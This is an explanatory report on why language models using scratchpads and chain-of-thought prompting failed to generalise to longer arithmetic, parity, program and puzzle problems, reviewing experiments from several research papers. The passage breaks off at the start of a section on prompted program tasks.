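# Why language models that wrote out their steps failed on longer problems, 2022 to early 2023

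## Scratchpads, chain of thought and the test of longer problems

A language model is a neural network that predicts what comes next in a text. It builds an answer one token (a word, part of a word or single character) at a time, adding each token to the text before predicting the next. In 2021 and 2022, researchers found that such models solve more multi-step problems, such as long sums, when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. Tests in 2022 and early 2023 showed that many of these models went wrong on problems longer than the examples they had learned from.

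A person who can add three-digit numbers on paper can also add thirty-digit numbers, given patience, because the method is the same. A model that fails on the longer numbers may never have learned the method, or it may have learned the method but failed for some other reason.

### Why writing steps can help

These models are transformers, which process text in a forward pass through a stack of layers. Within each layer, an operation called attention lets every position in the text draw on information from other positions. The last layer yields a prediction for the next token. Engineers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so each token gets the same number of successive stages of computation, whether it completes "2 + 2 =" or begins the sum of two fifty-digit numbers. A longer input gives each layer more work but adds no layers. *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues,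 2021) attributes the models' trouble with algorithms at least partly to the fact that a model that must answer in one pass cannot use more computation for a harder problem.

The limit matters in addition because a model writes a number from left to right, starting with the most significant digit. Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021), in *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, give the example of 52 plus 148. The first digit of the answer, 200, depends on a carry from the tens column, which depends on a carry from the units. A model that answers directly has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit.

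When a model writes out its steps, each written token brings another forward pass, so the total computation grows with the number of steps. The results also stay in the text, where the model can look them up through attention in later passes instead of holding them all in its activations (the internal values that pass from layer to layer). Nye and colleagues hoped that writing results down would also stop small inaccuracies from building up, because an internal value can be slightly off, while a written digit is exactly a 6 or exactly a 7.

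The extra passes through the model seem to do little on their own. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) had large models write dots before the answer, one for each character in the problem's equation. Accuracy on grade-school word problems was about the same as with no steps, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered, at least for those models.

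### The scratchpad for 29 + 57

A scratchpad is a set of intermediate steps in a fixed format that a model learns to write before its answer. For addition, Nye and colleagues used the column method taught in school. The model starts with the rightmost column, writes down the last digit of each column's sum, and carries a 1 to the next column if the sum exceeds 9. Their scratchpad for 29 + 57 has four lines.

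| Line | Text | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `2 9 + 5 7 , C: 0` | Copy the problem. The carry, marked C, starts at 0. |
| 2 | `2 + 5 , 6 C: 1` | 9 + 7 = 16. Write the 6 after the comma and carry the 1. |
| 3 | `, 8 6 C: 0` | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8. Write the 8 in front of the 6 and carry 0. |
| 4 | `0 8 6` | No columns remain. Put the last carry in front of the digits. |

The model then closes the scratchpad and writes the answer, 8 6. In the scratchpad, digits before the comma have not yet been added, and digits after it are the finished part of the sum. The spaces make each digit a separate token.

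Each line of the scratchpad follows from the line above it by one small calculation, which involves at most two digits and a carry, however long the numbers are. Longer numbers require more copying and more lines, with the number of lines always two more than the number of digits in each addend. Not counting carries, the scratchpad for 29 + 57 contains 12 digits, and one in the same format for two ten-digit numbers contains 176.

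A chain of thought also consists of intermediate steps, but in ordinary language. In an example from Wei and colleagues, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The chain of thought is that he started with 5, that two cans of 3 make 6, and that 5 + 6 = 11. For 29 + 57, a chain of thought might be "20 and 50 make 70, 9 and 7 make 16, and 70 and 16 make 86." This is correct and shorter than the scratchpad, but it does not specify how to split up a pair of twelve-digit numbers. On the other hand, ordinary language can handle word problems for which nobody has written out an algorithm. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (Anil, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats the two terms as synonyms. The difference still matters for length, because an informal explanation may not establish in advance what the additional steps of a longer problem should look like, as a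 fixed format does.

### Fine-tuning, prompting and the lengths a model has seen

All these models first learn to predict a very large body of general text, a stage called pretraining. Researchers then have two main ways to get them to write out their steps.

Fine-tuning is further training on examples of one task, and it changes the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine how the network computes. Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100,000 sums whose numbers had between one and eight digits. The seen lengths are then one to eight. A fresh sum within that range is in-distribution, and the nine- and ten-digit sums that they also tried are out-of-distribution. (Models with a scratchpad did better on those longer sums than models without one.)

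Few-shot prompting does not change the model's weights. The researcher puts a few solved examples in the model's input, followed by a new problem, and the model continues the pattern. The lengths that count as seen are therefore those of the examples in the prompt. In one task, Wei and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". The examples in the prompt all had names of two words, and the out-of-distribution tests had names of three and four. Solving problems longer than any in the training data or the prompt's examples is called length generalization.

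It is harder to tell which problem lengths a prompted model has already seen. Its pretraining text may include sums or coin-flipping puzzles longer than any in the prompt, and experimenters can rarely check. A fine-tuned model was also pretrained, but its fine-tuning examples at least set a known range of lengths for the exact format being tested.

### Three senses of "longer"

A problem can be longer because it has more symbols, takes more sequential steps, or has greater depth. In column addition all three rise together, because one more digit in each number adds two symbols, one column, and one link to the chain of carries. A failure on longer sums therefore cannot show which kind of growth caused it. Anil and colleagues chose two tasks in which the three measures do not all rise together.

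The first was parity, the task of saying whether a string of bits contains an even or an odd number of ones. A simple procedure reads the bits from left to right and tracks whether the count of ones so far is odd or even. For 1 0 1 1, the running answer is odd, odd, even, odd. Only a one changes the answer, so a string can require more changes without being longer. Anil and colleagues kept every string at 30 bits and fine-tuned models, with no written steps, on strings containing 10 to 20 ones. Accuracy was 100% inside that range and no better than guessing outside it, even though the test strings were no longer than the training strings. They suspected that the models had learned to count all the ones at once and match the count to an answer, which doesn't help with counts that never appeared in training. A shortcut is a learned rule like this one, which gives right answers at the training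 lengths but is not the general procedure.

The second task used short programs that assign true or false to variables, and the model had to give the value of the last one. Such a program can be drawn as a computation graph, where each node is an intermediate result and each edge shows what it was computed from. Depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps. If a five-line program sets p, q, r and s to fixed values and then sets t to "p or s", its depth is 1. If it instead sets p to true and makes each of q, r, s and t the opposite of the variable before it, its depth is 4. Anil and colleagues found that fine-tuned models that answered directly did well on programs with more operations than any in training, as long as the depth stayed within the training range.

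Depth depends on the procedure as well as the problem. Finding the parity of 16 bits from left to right takes 15 operations in sequence. Combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes only four levels. The second procedure suits a transformer better because its layers can do many small operations in parallel. Anil and colleagues concluded that transformers tend towards such parallel solutions.

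### Why length serves as a test

Arithmetic suits this kind of test because its rules are simple and exactly known. Nogueira and colleagues point out that a model that had learned the rules of addition could add numbers of any length. Whatever the length, column addition requires only the order in which to take the columns and 200 basic sums, each of two digits and a carry of 0 or 1.

A large network could easily memorize the answers for all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers, but there are about 8 × 10<sup>19</sup> ordered pairs of ten-digit numbers, and no training set covers more than a tiny fraction of them. A model could also learn one of many shortcuts that work at the lengths in its training data but fail beyond them. Memorized answers, shortcuts and the general procedure all give the right answer at familiar lengths, so tests at those lengths cannot show which one a model is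 using. Testing on longer problems can help, because success there is hard to explain by stored answers, though failure may have causes other than the lack of a general procedure.

A model that could learn a method from short problems and apply it to long ones would also be useful in practice, because long problems are scarce. Anil and colleagues show that the numbers of proofs in the Archive of Formal Proofs, and of worked solutions in a well-known collection of mathematics problems, fall steeply as length increases.

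### Models that answer directly

Language models struggled with longer problems before scratchpads were introduced. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, could add short numbers after seeing a few examples in its prompt, with no special training. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested it on 2,000 random sums at each size. It got 100% right for numbers of up to two digits, 80.2% for up to three, about 25% for four, and 9 or 10% for five.

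To check whether the model had memorized short sums, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. They also noticed that many wrong answers came from a missed carry, which they took as a sign that the model was attempting the calculation rather than recalling memorized answers. The search is good evidence that the model had not memorized whole problems, but the missed carries are weaker evidence, since a model that had learned little more than single-column sums would also miss carries.

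Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, looked for a subtler dependence on the training data. They used GPT-J-6B, a smaller model whose pretraining text is public, and counted how often each number occurs in that text. With two examples in the prompt, multiplication was 77.6 percentage points more accurate for the most frequent tenth of first operands than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, which the model did much better overall, the gap was 16.8 points. It is hard to see why 24 should be so much easier to multiply than 23 if the model were simply applying the rules of arithmetic. Razeghi and colleagues rightly make no causal claim, since frequent numbers may be easier for other reasons. Round numbers, for example, are both common in text and easy to multiply. The frequency gap also disappeared on one task, converting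 decades to years, which only requires putting a zero on the end. With eight examples, the model reached 99.6% accuracy on it.

Fine-tuning helped models solve longer problems but did not remove the limit on length. Nogueira and colleagues fine-tuned several sizes of T5, a pretrained transformer that turns one piece of text into another, to add and subtract without intermediate steps. They marked the place value of every digit, writing 832 as "8 10e2 3 10e1 2 10e0". When training and test numbers both ran up to 60 digits, every size of model scored at least 99.8% on addition. Models trained on up to 15 digits scored zero on 20-digit numbers. When models were trained on up to 50 digits and tested on 60, the largest, with 3 billion parameters, scored 98.8%, though the test numbers were only ten digits longer than those in training. The 770-million-parameter model scored 44.2%, and the smallest,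 with 60 million, scored close to zero. Some failures were odd. For example, a model trained on up to 30 digits and tested on 60 wrote the place markers correctly from 10e60 down to 10e38, skipped to 10e27, and then continued correctly to the end.

Language models have since become good at short sums, but not at long ones. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), four openly available models with no special training in arithmetic scored between 98.5% and 100% on simple additions. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues asked leading models of 2024 and 2025 to write only the answer to sums of 1 to 100 digits. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. Most of the errors by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Pro were consistent with either shifting one number sideways against the other or mishandling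 a carry in a column that summed to 9 or 10.

### Two readings of a correct solution

A scratchpad seems to give readers more to judge than a direct answer does, because it also shows the procedure. A model might write all four lines for 29 + 57 without a mistake.

The model may have carried out the addition procedure. In that case, it got the 8 in the third line by adding the 2, the 5 and the carried 1 from the line above, and it would do the same with other digits and more columns. Or it may have reproduced a familiar pattern. Its training data contained thousands of scratchpads with this layout and similar digits in similar places, which made these four lines a likely continuation. The model would then have written the carry because the examples have carries there, whether or not it used the carry to get the 8. Anil and colleagues, citing the frequency results of Razeghi and colleagues,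 raise the possibility that language models owe their performance to "surface-level memorization" and have not learned the correct algorithm. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a network that writes a chain of thought is "actually 'reasoning'".

A model that carries out the procedure should still solve problems longer than those it was trained on, apart from occasional slips, while one that reproduces patterns should falter beyond the lengths of its familiar examples. A model could also combine the two, for example by adding each column with a general rule but relying on a familiar layout to find which two digits to add next.

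## Models fine-tuned on written steps

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test of these two possibilities than prompting does, because the experimenters choose every example of the written format and so know how long the longest one is. The paper that introduced the scratchpad included the first such test, and the results were encouraging.

### Two digits past the training range

Nye and colleagues fine-tuned models with between 2 million and 1 billion parameters on their 100,000 sums of one to eight digits. Each model trained for 5,000 training steps of 32 sums each, so each sum came up once or twice. They tested the models on 10,000 new sums from the same range and on 1,000 sums each of nine and ten digits. For comparison, they trained other models to write only the answer.

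Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad solved sums of up to eight digits, while models without one failed even at 1 billion parameters. On nine and ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, but those with one improved steadily with size. Nye and colleagues concluded that scratchpads improve generalization to larger problems.

Nye and colleagues tested whether the scratchpad helped only by giving the models more to learn from. They took models trained with a scratchpad and trained them further to answer directly. The earlier training brought no significant benefit, which suggests that the models had to write the steps during the test to gain from them.

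Ten-digit numbers are only a quarter longer than eight-digit ones, but the scratchpad grows faster than the numbers because each line copies out all the digits still to be added. Not counting carries, it contains 117 digits for two eight-digit numbers and 176 for two ten-digit numbers. Some success on texts about 50% longer than any in training is some evidence that the models could handle longer problems. But the test ended at ten digits, so it doesn't show the length at which they would have failed. Accuracy also rose steadily with model size, so there was still hope that larger models would handle longer numbers.

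### From two steps to three and four

*Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (Magister, Mallinson and colleagues, 2022) includes a small experiment that lengthened the problems by a larger proportion. The researchers fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on two puzzles that Wei and colleagues had used. One was the last-letter puzzle. In the other, a coin starts heads up, several people in turn either flip it or leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. Each puzzle had 1,000 training examples, all of length two (two words or two people), with chains of thought supplied by a fixed template.

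| Puzzle | Test length | Trained on answers only | Trained on written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Last letters | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Coin flips | 3 | 13.1% | 86.7% |
| Coin flips | 4 | 73.8% | 70.5% |

Neither model got any of the longer names right on the last-letters task. Longer names require longer answers, so a model that had learned to write exactly two letters would score zero.

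On the coin task, the model without written steps scored 13.1% with three people, which is odd because guessing between two answers would give about 50%. It was probably following a rule that worked for two people and usually gave the wrong answer for three. Written steps raised that score greatly, but with four people the model did slightly worse with them than without them.

The model may have solved the puzzles with two flips or fewer, the most a two-person puzzle can contain, and got all the others wrong. If each person flips half the time, it would then score 87.5% on three-person puzzles and 68.8% on four-person puzzles, close to the 86.7% and 70.5% that Magister and colleagues report. This may be a coincidence, since the scores alone do not show which puzzles the model got wrong.

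### Parity and programs at about twice the length

Anil and colleagues tested much larger models on much longer problems. They fine-tuned four language models from Google's LaMDA family, with 244 million, 422 million, 1 billion and 64 billion parameters.

For parity, they generated a million strings of random bits. The main text gives the training lengths as 10 to 21 bits, and the appendix gives 3 to 20. Both give test lengths of up to 40 bits, about twice the longest training length in either case.

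In the programs for their second task, each line either switches a variable between true and false or combines it with another using "and", "or" or "exclusive or" (true when exactly one of the two is true). Almost every line affects the final answer, so the model cannot safely skip any. The training programs had 3 to 8 lines, and the test programs had up to 19.

Without a scratchpad, all the models were perfect or nearly perfect on problems of the lengths they were trained on, but their accuracy fell quickly on longer ones. Size made little difference, and a model with 64 billion parameters failed in much the same way as one with 244 million. This is evidence against the hope that the steady gains in Nye and colleagues' addition tests would continue as models grew.

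Anil and colleagues also trained a 422-million-parameter model on programs with their lines shuffled. Nobody could execute such a program, because the result depends on the order of the lines, so any success had to come from looser clues, perhaps how often "or" appears. On programs longer than those in training, models trained on correctly ordered lines did about as well as models trained on shuffled ones. This suggests that whatever the models trained on ordered lines had learned about executing short programs did not help them with long ones.

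In the separate 30-bit parity experiment described above, which also used no scratchpad, accuracy outside the training range was no better than guessing on average, but it swung between 0% and nearly 100% as the number of ones changed. Anil and colleagues explain that the models tended to answer according to whether ones or zeros were much more common in the string. Strings with 25 ones and strings with 26 ones would then get the same answer, which is correct for only one of the two groups.

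Models fine-tuned to write out their steps on parity and program problems were again nearly perfect at the training lengths and poor beyond them, and scale did not help. For parity, the scratchpad gives the running answer after each bit, so 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 becomes 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0, whose last bit is the answer. For programs, the model copies out the program and adds a comment after each line with the new value of the variable. Anil and colleagues describe the addition results of Nye and colleagues as modest and present their own findings as a correction to the impression those results had given. Prompting a large LaMDA model with a few short worked examples did help it with longer parity problems.

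### What goes wrong in a long scratchpad

The failure with a scratchpad is more puzzling than the failure without one, because each step of the parity scratchpad needs only two bits, the running answer just written and the next bit of the input. That calculation is the same whether the string has eight bits or forty.

The location of the input bit does change with the string's length. The scratchpad starts where the input ends, so the bit needed for each step is about as many tokens back as the string has bits. In a 40-bit string it is about 40 tokens back, and a model trained on strings of up to 20 bits has never had to retrieve a bit from that far back.

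This might matter because of the position encoding, the part of a transformer that represents each token's position. LaMDA's version strengthens or weakens attention between two tokens according to the distance between them, by amounts learned in training. If no training example requires attending to distant tokens, the model may never learn useful amounts for long distances.

Anil and colleagues also suspected that the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of a text, contributed to the failures. A model trained only on solutions of 20 steps or fewer may produce the token too early on a longer problem. Learning to predict the token may also affect how the model represents the rest of the text.

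They tested both explanations by adding dummy tokens to the left and right of the input and the scratchpad. A six-bit problem might look like this:

- **Input:** `- - 0 1 1 1 0 1 - - - -`
- **Scratchpad:** `- - 0 1 0 1 1 0 - - - -`

Every padded problem has the same total number of tokens, so long strings end no later than short ones. Every input bit is also the same distance from the step that uses it. The padding helped, but the models still had serious trouble with long strings, so neither untrained distances nor early stopping could be the whole cause.

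Scoring each step separately showed that when the input was longer than any in training, the models made mistakes even in the early steps, at places in the scratchpad they had filled correctly many times for shorter strings. Error rates rose abruptly once the input passed the training lengths. A buildup of small errors could not alone explain this, because the first few steps of a long problem would then be as accurate as those of a short one. Anil and colleagues concluded that the models' attention was not picking out the relevant part of a long input.

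Anil and colleagues then tried hiding everything the model did not need. Suppose the input is 1 1 0 1 1 and the model has written 1 0 0 so far. The next step needs only the fourth input bit, which is 1, and the last running answer, which is 0. The other bits are distractors. They trained four models on padded problems, hiding the distractors in the input, in the scratchpad, in both or in neither. The model with both sets hidden generalized perfectly to longer strings. Distractors in the input did more harm than those in the scratchpad.

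The procedure requires a model to find two bits and then combine them. Hiding the distractors does the finding for the model and leaves only the combining, which has four possible inputs. The perfect score shows that combining two bits does not itself get harder as the string gets longer. Any of these networks could memorize four cases, though, so the score does not show that the models without masking had learned the combining rule and failed only at finding the bits.

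The same distinction may help explain why Nye and colleagues' models did better. Each line of their addition scratchpad copies out only the digits still to be added, so the next two are always in the same places, one just before the plus sign and the other just before the comma. In the parity scratchpad, no symbol marks the next bit, so the model has to keep its place in an unbroken row of ones and zeros. The two tests also differ in task, model and distance, so the comparison cannot show how much the format contributed.

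### Equal in training, unequal beyond it

In Anil and colleagues' parity experiments without a scratchpad, a fine-tuned model's performance at the training lengths was not a good guide to its performance on longer strings. They trained the same model on the same data with different learning rates (how much the weights change at each training step) and batch sizes (the number of examples used in each step). The resulting models had about the same loss, or prediction error, at the training lengths, but some did far better than others on longer strings. Engineers usually judge a fine-tuned model by its performance on fresh examples like those in its training data. In many other tasks, this also gives a good idea of how the model will do on somewhat different data.

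This can happen because the training data do not determine the rule for longer strings. Suppose no training string has more than 20 ones. A model that tracks odd and even bit by bit will get all of them right, and so will a model that counts the ones and has memorized whether each number up to 20 is odd or even. The second model has not learned whether 21 is odd or even, so the two differ only on strings with more than 20 ones. Since both can make the same predictions on the training data and have the same loss, incidental features of the training process may determine which solution is learned.

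Anil and colleagues got the best results on longer problems with higher learning rates, so they used the highest rate at which training remained stable. Their published failures therefore occurred despite an effort to tune this setting. But the variation in results is a reason for caution about any single fine-tuned model that fails on longer problems, because another with the same design, data and training score might do better. Pretraining seems to have mattered little, since in early experiments they could often get similar results at all lengths from models trained from scratch.

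### Why a transformer counts

Tracking parity bit by bit looks like the natural solution to a person. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, explain why a transformer may arrive at a different one. They studied procedures that have a fixed number of possible states and a rule for moving between them. If q<sub>t</sub> is the state after t inputs and σ<sub>t</sub> is the latest input, the procedure is

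q<sub>t</sub> = δ(q<sub>t−1</sub>, σ<sub>t</sub>),

where δ is the rule. For parity, the state is "odd" or "even", a one switches it and a zero leaves it alone. Keeping track of a position on a line, with steps to the left and right, also has this form.

Following the rule literally takes T steps in sequence for an input of length T, which a transformer with far fewer than T layers cannot do in one pass. But Liu and colleagues proved that for any procedure of this kind, some transformer computes exactly the right states with a number of layers that grows only with the logarithm of T. It combines inputs in pairs, as in the four-level parity procedure above. Many procedures need even fewer layers, and parity needs only one. Attention adds up the ones across the whole string, and the rest of the layer converts the total into odd or even.

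Liu and colleagues call any such solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input, even if the solution is correct. The last operation is difficult because standard network units have no built-in way to alternate between odd and even forever, so in this construction the network has to memorize the answer for each total. If training covers only some totals, the network learns only part of the solution, which is then a shortcut in the sense used earlier in this report because it fails on unfamiliar problems.

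They found that ordinary training does produce such solutions. They trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 procedures, using random inputs 100 symbols long. On every procedure, the best of 20 training runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new inputs, although training was unstable and many runs did worse. Memorization cannot explain this accuracy, because the models were trained on at most a million inputs and there are about 10<sup>30</sup> strings of 100 bits.

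On parity, however, accuracy fell when Liu and colleagues made ones more or less common than in training, where half the bits were ones. More than 99% of random 100-bit strings contain between 35 and 65 ones, so a model can score almost perfectly on them even if it fails on strings with 20 or 80. When Liu and colleagues sorted the results by the number of ones, the models failed at the unfamiliar totals, as the counting explanation predicts. Anil and colleagues' 30-bit experiment also fits it.

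Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the shorter training strings, so that the models practiced with all the positions in the longer ones, helped but did not fully solve the problem. This agrees with what Anil and colleagues found when they padded their strings. An LSTM, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries its state forward, stayed perfectly accurate at every length.

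Liu and colleagues got a transformer to behave in the same way by training it to write out the states one after another, as in a scratchpad, and building in a bias that makes attention favour recent tokens. The model kept perfect accuracy on strings with unusual numbers of ones and on longer strings, both for parity and for a task with nested brackets. The bias plausibly works because each new state depends only on the previous state and one new input. A model that mainly attends to recent tokens can easily use the previous state but has difficulty adding up the whole string. Anil and colleagues got a similar result by hiding the distractors, but that required knowing which two bits mattered at every step. A bias towards recent tokens is a much weaker hint, so this model's success is better evidence that transformers can learn the sequential procedure from examples.

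Counting would also let a model write correct steps without using them. In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues had transformers produce all the running states in a single pass, without feeding any back in. For parity, those states are exactly the bits in Anil and colleagues' scratchpad. A model could fill in each bit by counting the ones in the input up to that point, without using the running answer it had just written. The scratchpad would look like step-by-step work, but each line would be a separate calculation. Such a model would rely heavily on input bits that the sequential procedure ignores, which would fit the finding that distractors in the input did more harm than those in the scratchpad.

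However, difficulty with counting cannot fully explain the scratchpad failures. The first few running answers involve only small totals, whatever the length of the string, yet Anil and colleagues' models got even those wrong on long inputs. Something about long inputs also disrupted the models' search for the right bits.

### Training on a single length

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), Zhao, Tan and colleagues controlled the training data more tightly than the earlier experiments did. They trained most of their models from scratch on an artificial task, because the original training data of pretrained models is hard to trace. The task uses strings of letters and two operations. One shifts every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so A P P L becomes N C C Y. The other moves the first letter to the end, so N C C Y becomes C C Y N. Each problem gives a string and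 a list of operations, and the model writes the intermediate string before the answer.

When Zhao and colleagues trained models only on four-letter strings, the models solved 100% of new four-letter problems but none with two, three, five or six letters. The models tended to write strings of the length they had seen in training. For example, given the input I G L L Q, the model answered T Y Y V instead of the correct T Y Y D V.

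The models also failed on shorter strings, doing no better with three letters than with five. Most explanations for trouble with long problems, such as a lack of computation or the build-up of small errors, imply that short problems should be easy. The difficulty was therefore the difference in length from the training examples, rather than length itself.

The same pattern appeared when the number of operations changed. Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned two openly available pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on problems with two operations. Both then solved all new problems with two operations but none with one. With three operations, LLaMA3-8B solved none and Qwen3-14B solved 0.26%. The models they trained from scratch showed much the same weaknesses whether they had tens of thousands of parameters or 3 billion.

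In one example, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to apply the 13-place shift once to A A B D. The model had trained on problems that apply this shift twice, which brings every letter back to where it started. The right answer is N N O Q, and the model wrote those letters, after four stray ones, as part of an intermediate step. It then applied a second shift and answered A A B D.

Zhao and colleagues conclude from these and related tests that chain of thought is "a brittle mirage" when problems differ from the training data. They attribute its successes to memorized or interpolated patterns rather than logical inference. In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, a blog post responding to the paper, Goedecke objects to the whole line of inquiry. He says that whether chain of thought is "really" reasoning is the least interesting question people could ask about it. Readers can assess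 the length results without settling that question.

Zhao and colleagues support their view with a theorem. With probability at least 1 − δ,

R<sub>test</sub> ≤ R<sub>train</sub> + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n).

Here R<sub>test</sub> is the expected loss on test problems, R<sub>train</sub> is the average loss on n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss on one problem. Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 when they follow the same distribution to 1 when they have nothing in common. The theorem gives an upper bound on the test loss that rises with Δ, but the loss itself need not rise. When every training string has four letters and every test string has five, Δ is 1 and the bound is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem would also hold for a model that solved every five-letter problem, so the case for the mirage depends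 on the experiments.

Zhao and colleagues' experiments were an unusually hard test of generalization. In four-letter strings, "move the first letter to the end" and "move the first letter to fourth place" are the same instruction, so the training data could not show a model which one was meant. Nye and colleagues trained their models on sums of eight different lengths, and Anil and colleagues trained theirs on strings of at least twelve different lengths, so those models at least had evidence that length could vary. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this evidence matters. Padding every training text to the same length did not help their models with strings of other lengths, but joining the texts together and cutting them into segments did. They attribute the improvement to the models' exposure to a wider range of lengths.

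The failures on problems with one operation are harder to explain. LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B were fine-tuned only on problems with two operations, so they too saw no variation in the number of operations. But each example ended with an intermediate string, the one remaining operation, and the result, so the models had practised one-operation problems thousands of times as the second half of longer ones. They could carry out that step as part of a two-operation problem but failed when it was the whole problem.

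## Models prompted with worked examples

Few-shot prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so the model keeps what it learned in pretraining about coins, spelling or odd numbers, and the examples mainly have to show it how to lay out a solution. In 2022, researchers at Google found that large prompted models could often use the same layout on problems longer than any of the examples, while fine-tuned models mostly could not. Accuracy still fell as the problems got longer, at a rate that depended on the model, the task and the layout of the steps.

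### From two words to four

Wei and colleagues tested prompting on the last-letter and coin-flip puzzles that Magister and colleagues later used for fine-tuning. Their worked examples all had two words or two people, and the tests had two, three or four. The models included LaMDA and PaLM, a newer family of Google models with up to 540 billion parameters. With a chain of thought in the examples, they got these percentages right:

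| Model | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 2 people | 3 people | 4 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 68B | 52.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 83.2 | 69.1 | 59.6 |
| LaMDA 137B | 77.5 | 34.4 | 13.5 | 99.6 | 91.0 | 74.5 |
| PaLM 8B | 18.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 74.4 | 57.1 | 51.8 |
| PaLM 62B | 85.0 | 59.6 | 13.4 | 96.8 | 91.0 | 72.4 |
| PaLM 540B | 99.4 | 94.8 | 63.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |

Without written steps, the models did badly on the longer puzzles. None got more than 0.2% of the three- and four-word names right. On coin puzzles with three or four people, they scored between 38% and 55%, where guessing would give about 50%. PaLM 540B answered 98.1% of two-person coin puzzles correctly but only 49.3% of three-person ones.

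Wei and colleagues say that chain of thought "facilitates length generalization" in large enough models, and it did compared with direct answers. But accuracy still fell sharply as names got longer. PaLM 540B went from 99.4% on two-word names to 63.0% on four-word names, and LaMDA 137B from 77.5% to 13.5%. The paper's main text mentions the drop only in a parenthesis. If PaLM 540B had slipped equally often on every word, it would still have got about 98.8% of four-word names right, so something about the longer names made the work itself harder.

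Prompting alone cannot explain why prompted models did better than fine-tuned ones. The 11-billion-parameter T5 that Magister and colleagues fine-tuned scored zero on longer names, but the prompted PaLM 8B did hardly any better. On three-person coin puzzles, the fine-tuned T5 scored 86.7% and PaLM 8B scored 57.1%. The comparison is rough because the two models differ in much besides the method, but only much larger models did well on longer names.

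The written steps contributed to the answers. When Wei and colleagues had LaMDA 137B give its answer before its chain of thought, its score on two-word names fell from 77.5% to zero, and on two-person coin puzzles from 99.6% to 50.2%. This is evidence against the idea that the model found its answers without using the steps.

The wording of the steps also mattered. Three of the paper's authors separately wrote chains of thought for the same coin examples, and LaMDA 137B scored 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4% with them. The puzzles involved only two people, so a change of wording could lower accuracy by 28 percentage points even on short problems. In a side experiment, two of the authors could not write a chain of thought that got a model to reverse a list of five items, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. A failure with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot do a task.

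### One state for every flip

Anil and colleagues took the coin puzzle much further, to 20 flips, and changed the layout of the steps. They gave a 128-billion-parameter LaMDA model, with no fine-tuning, a few solved puzzles of three or four flips each. (The main text describes an example with three, and the prompts in the appendix have four.) Suppose that Ana flips the coin, Ben doesn't and Cleo does. The two papers' layouts would then run roughly as follows:

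| Layout | Steps |
|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Ana and Cleo flipped the coin. That makes 2 flips, which is an even number. The coin started heads up, so it is still heads up. |
| Anil and colleagues | (3) Ana flips, so the coin turns to tails. (2) Ben doesn't flip, so it stays tails. (1) Cleo flips, so it turns to heads. |

In the first layout, the model counts the flips and then states whether the total is odd or even. Examples with two people can only show totals of 0, 1 and 2. On a longer puzzle, the model may have to write a total that no example contains, and it must have learned in pretraining whether that total is odd. A model that can handle no more than two flips would be expected to score 87.5% with three people and 68.8% with four. LaMDA 137B and PaLM 62B scored only a few points above those figures, but PaLM 540B scored far higher.

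In the second layout, longer puzzles don't require larger numbers. Each sentence depends on which way up the coin was and whether the next person flips it, which makes four cases. The worked examples show all four, so a 20-flip puzzle just needs more sentences of the same kinds.

Anil and colleagues describe the model's accuracy at up to 20 flips as "highly nontrivial", and they print one solution in which the model writes all 20 steps correctly. They attribute this to an ability they call "variable length template matching", in which the model picks up a sentence with gaps from a few short solutions, repeats it as many times as the new problem requires, and fills in the gaps. On this account, the examples already show the model how to continue a longer solution, so it only has to get each new state right.

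The model still has to find the right flip at each step, which is where the fine-tuned parity models went wrong. Unlike in the parity scratchpad, each flip in the coin puzzle has a person's name and a number, which the solution repeats, so the model can look for whatever follows the last name it wrote. These labels probably help, although the experiment did not isolate their effect. Numbering the flips upwards instead of down to 1 made no significant difference, although the countdown could have signalled when to stop.

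A model that fills each gap in this layout by using the state in the previous sentence is running the parity procedure, even though "template matching" may sound like the surface pattern that sceptics had in mind. Accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether LaMDA did this.

Anil and colleagues conclude that prompted models pick up templates that extrapolate to "arbitrary lengths", but their coin tests stopped at 20 flips. That is about five times the length of the examples, compared with double in the earlier tests. In their summary of the results, they also rate the accuracy of scratchpad prompting on longer problems as nontrivial, a grade below near-perfect.

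### Skills the model already had

Scratchpad prompting worked less well on the short true-or-false programs than on the coin problems. The layout was just as regular, but LaMDA was weak at the task to begin with.

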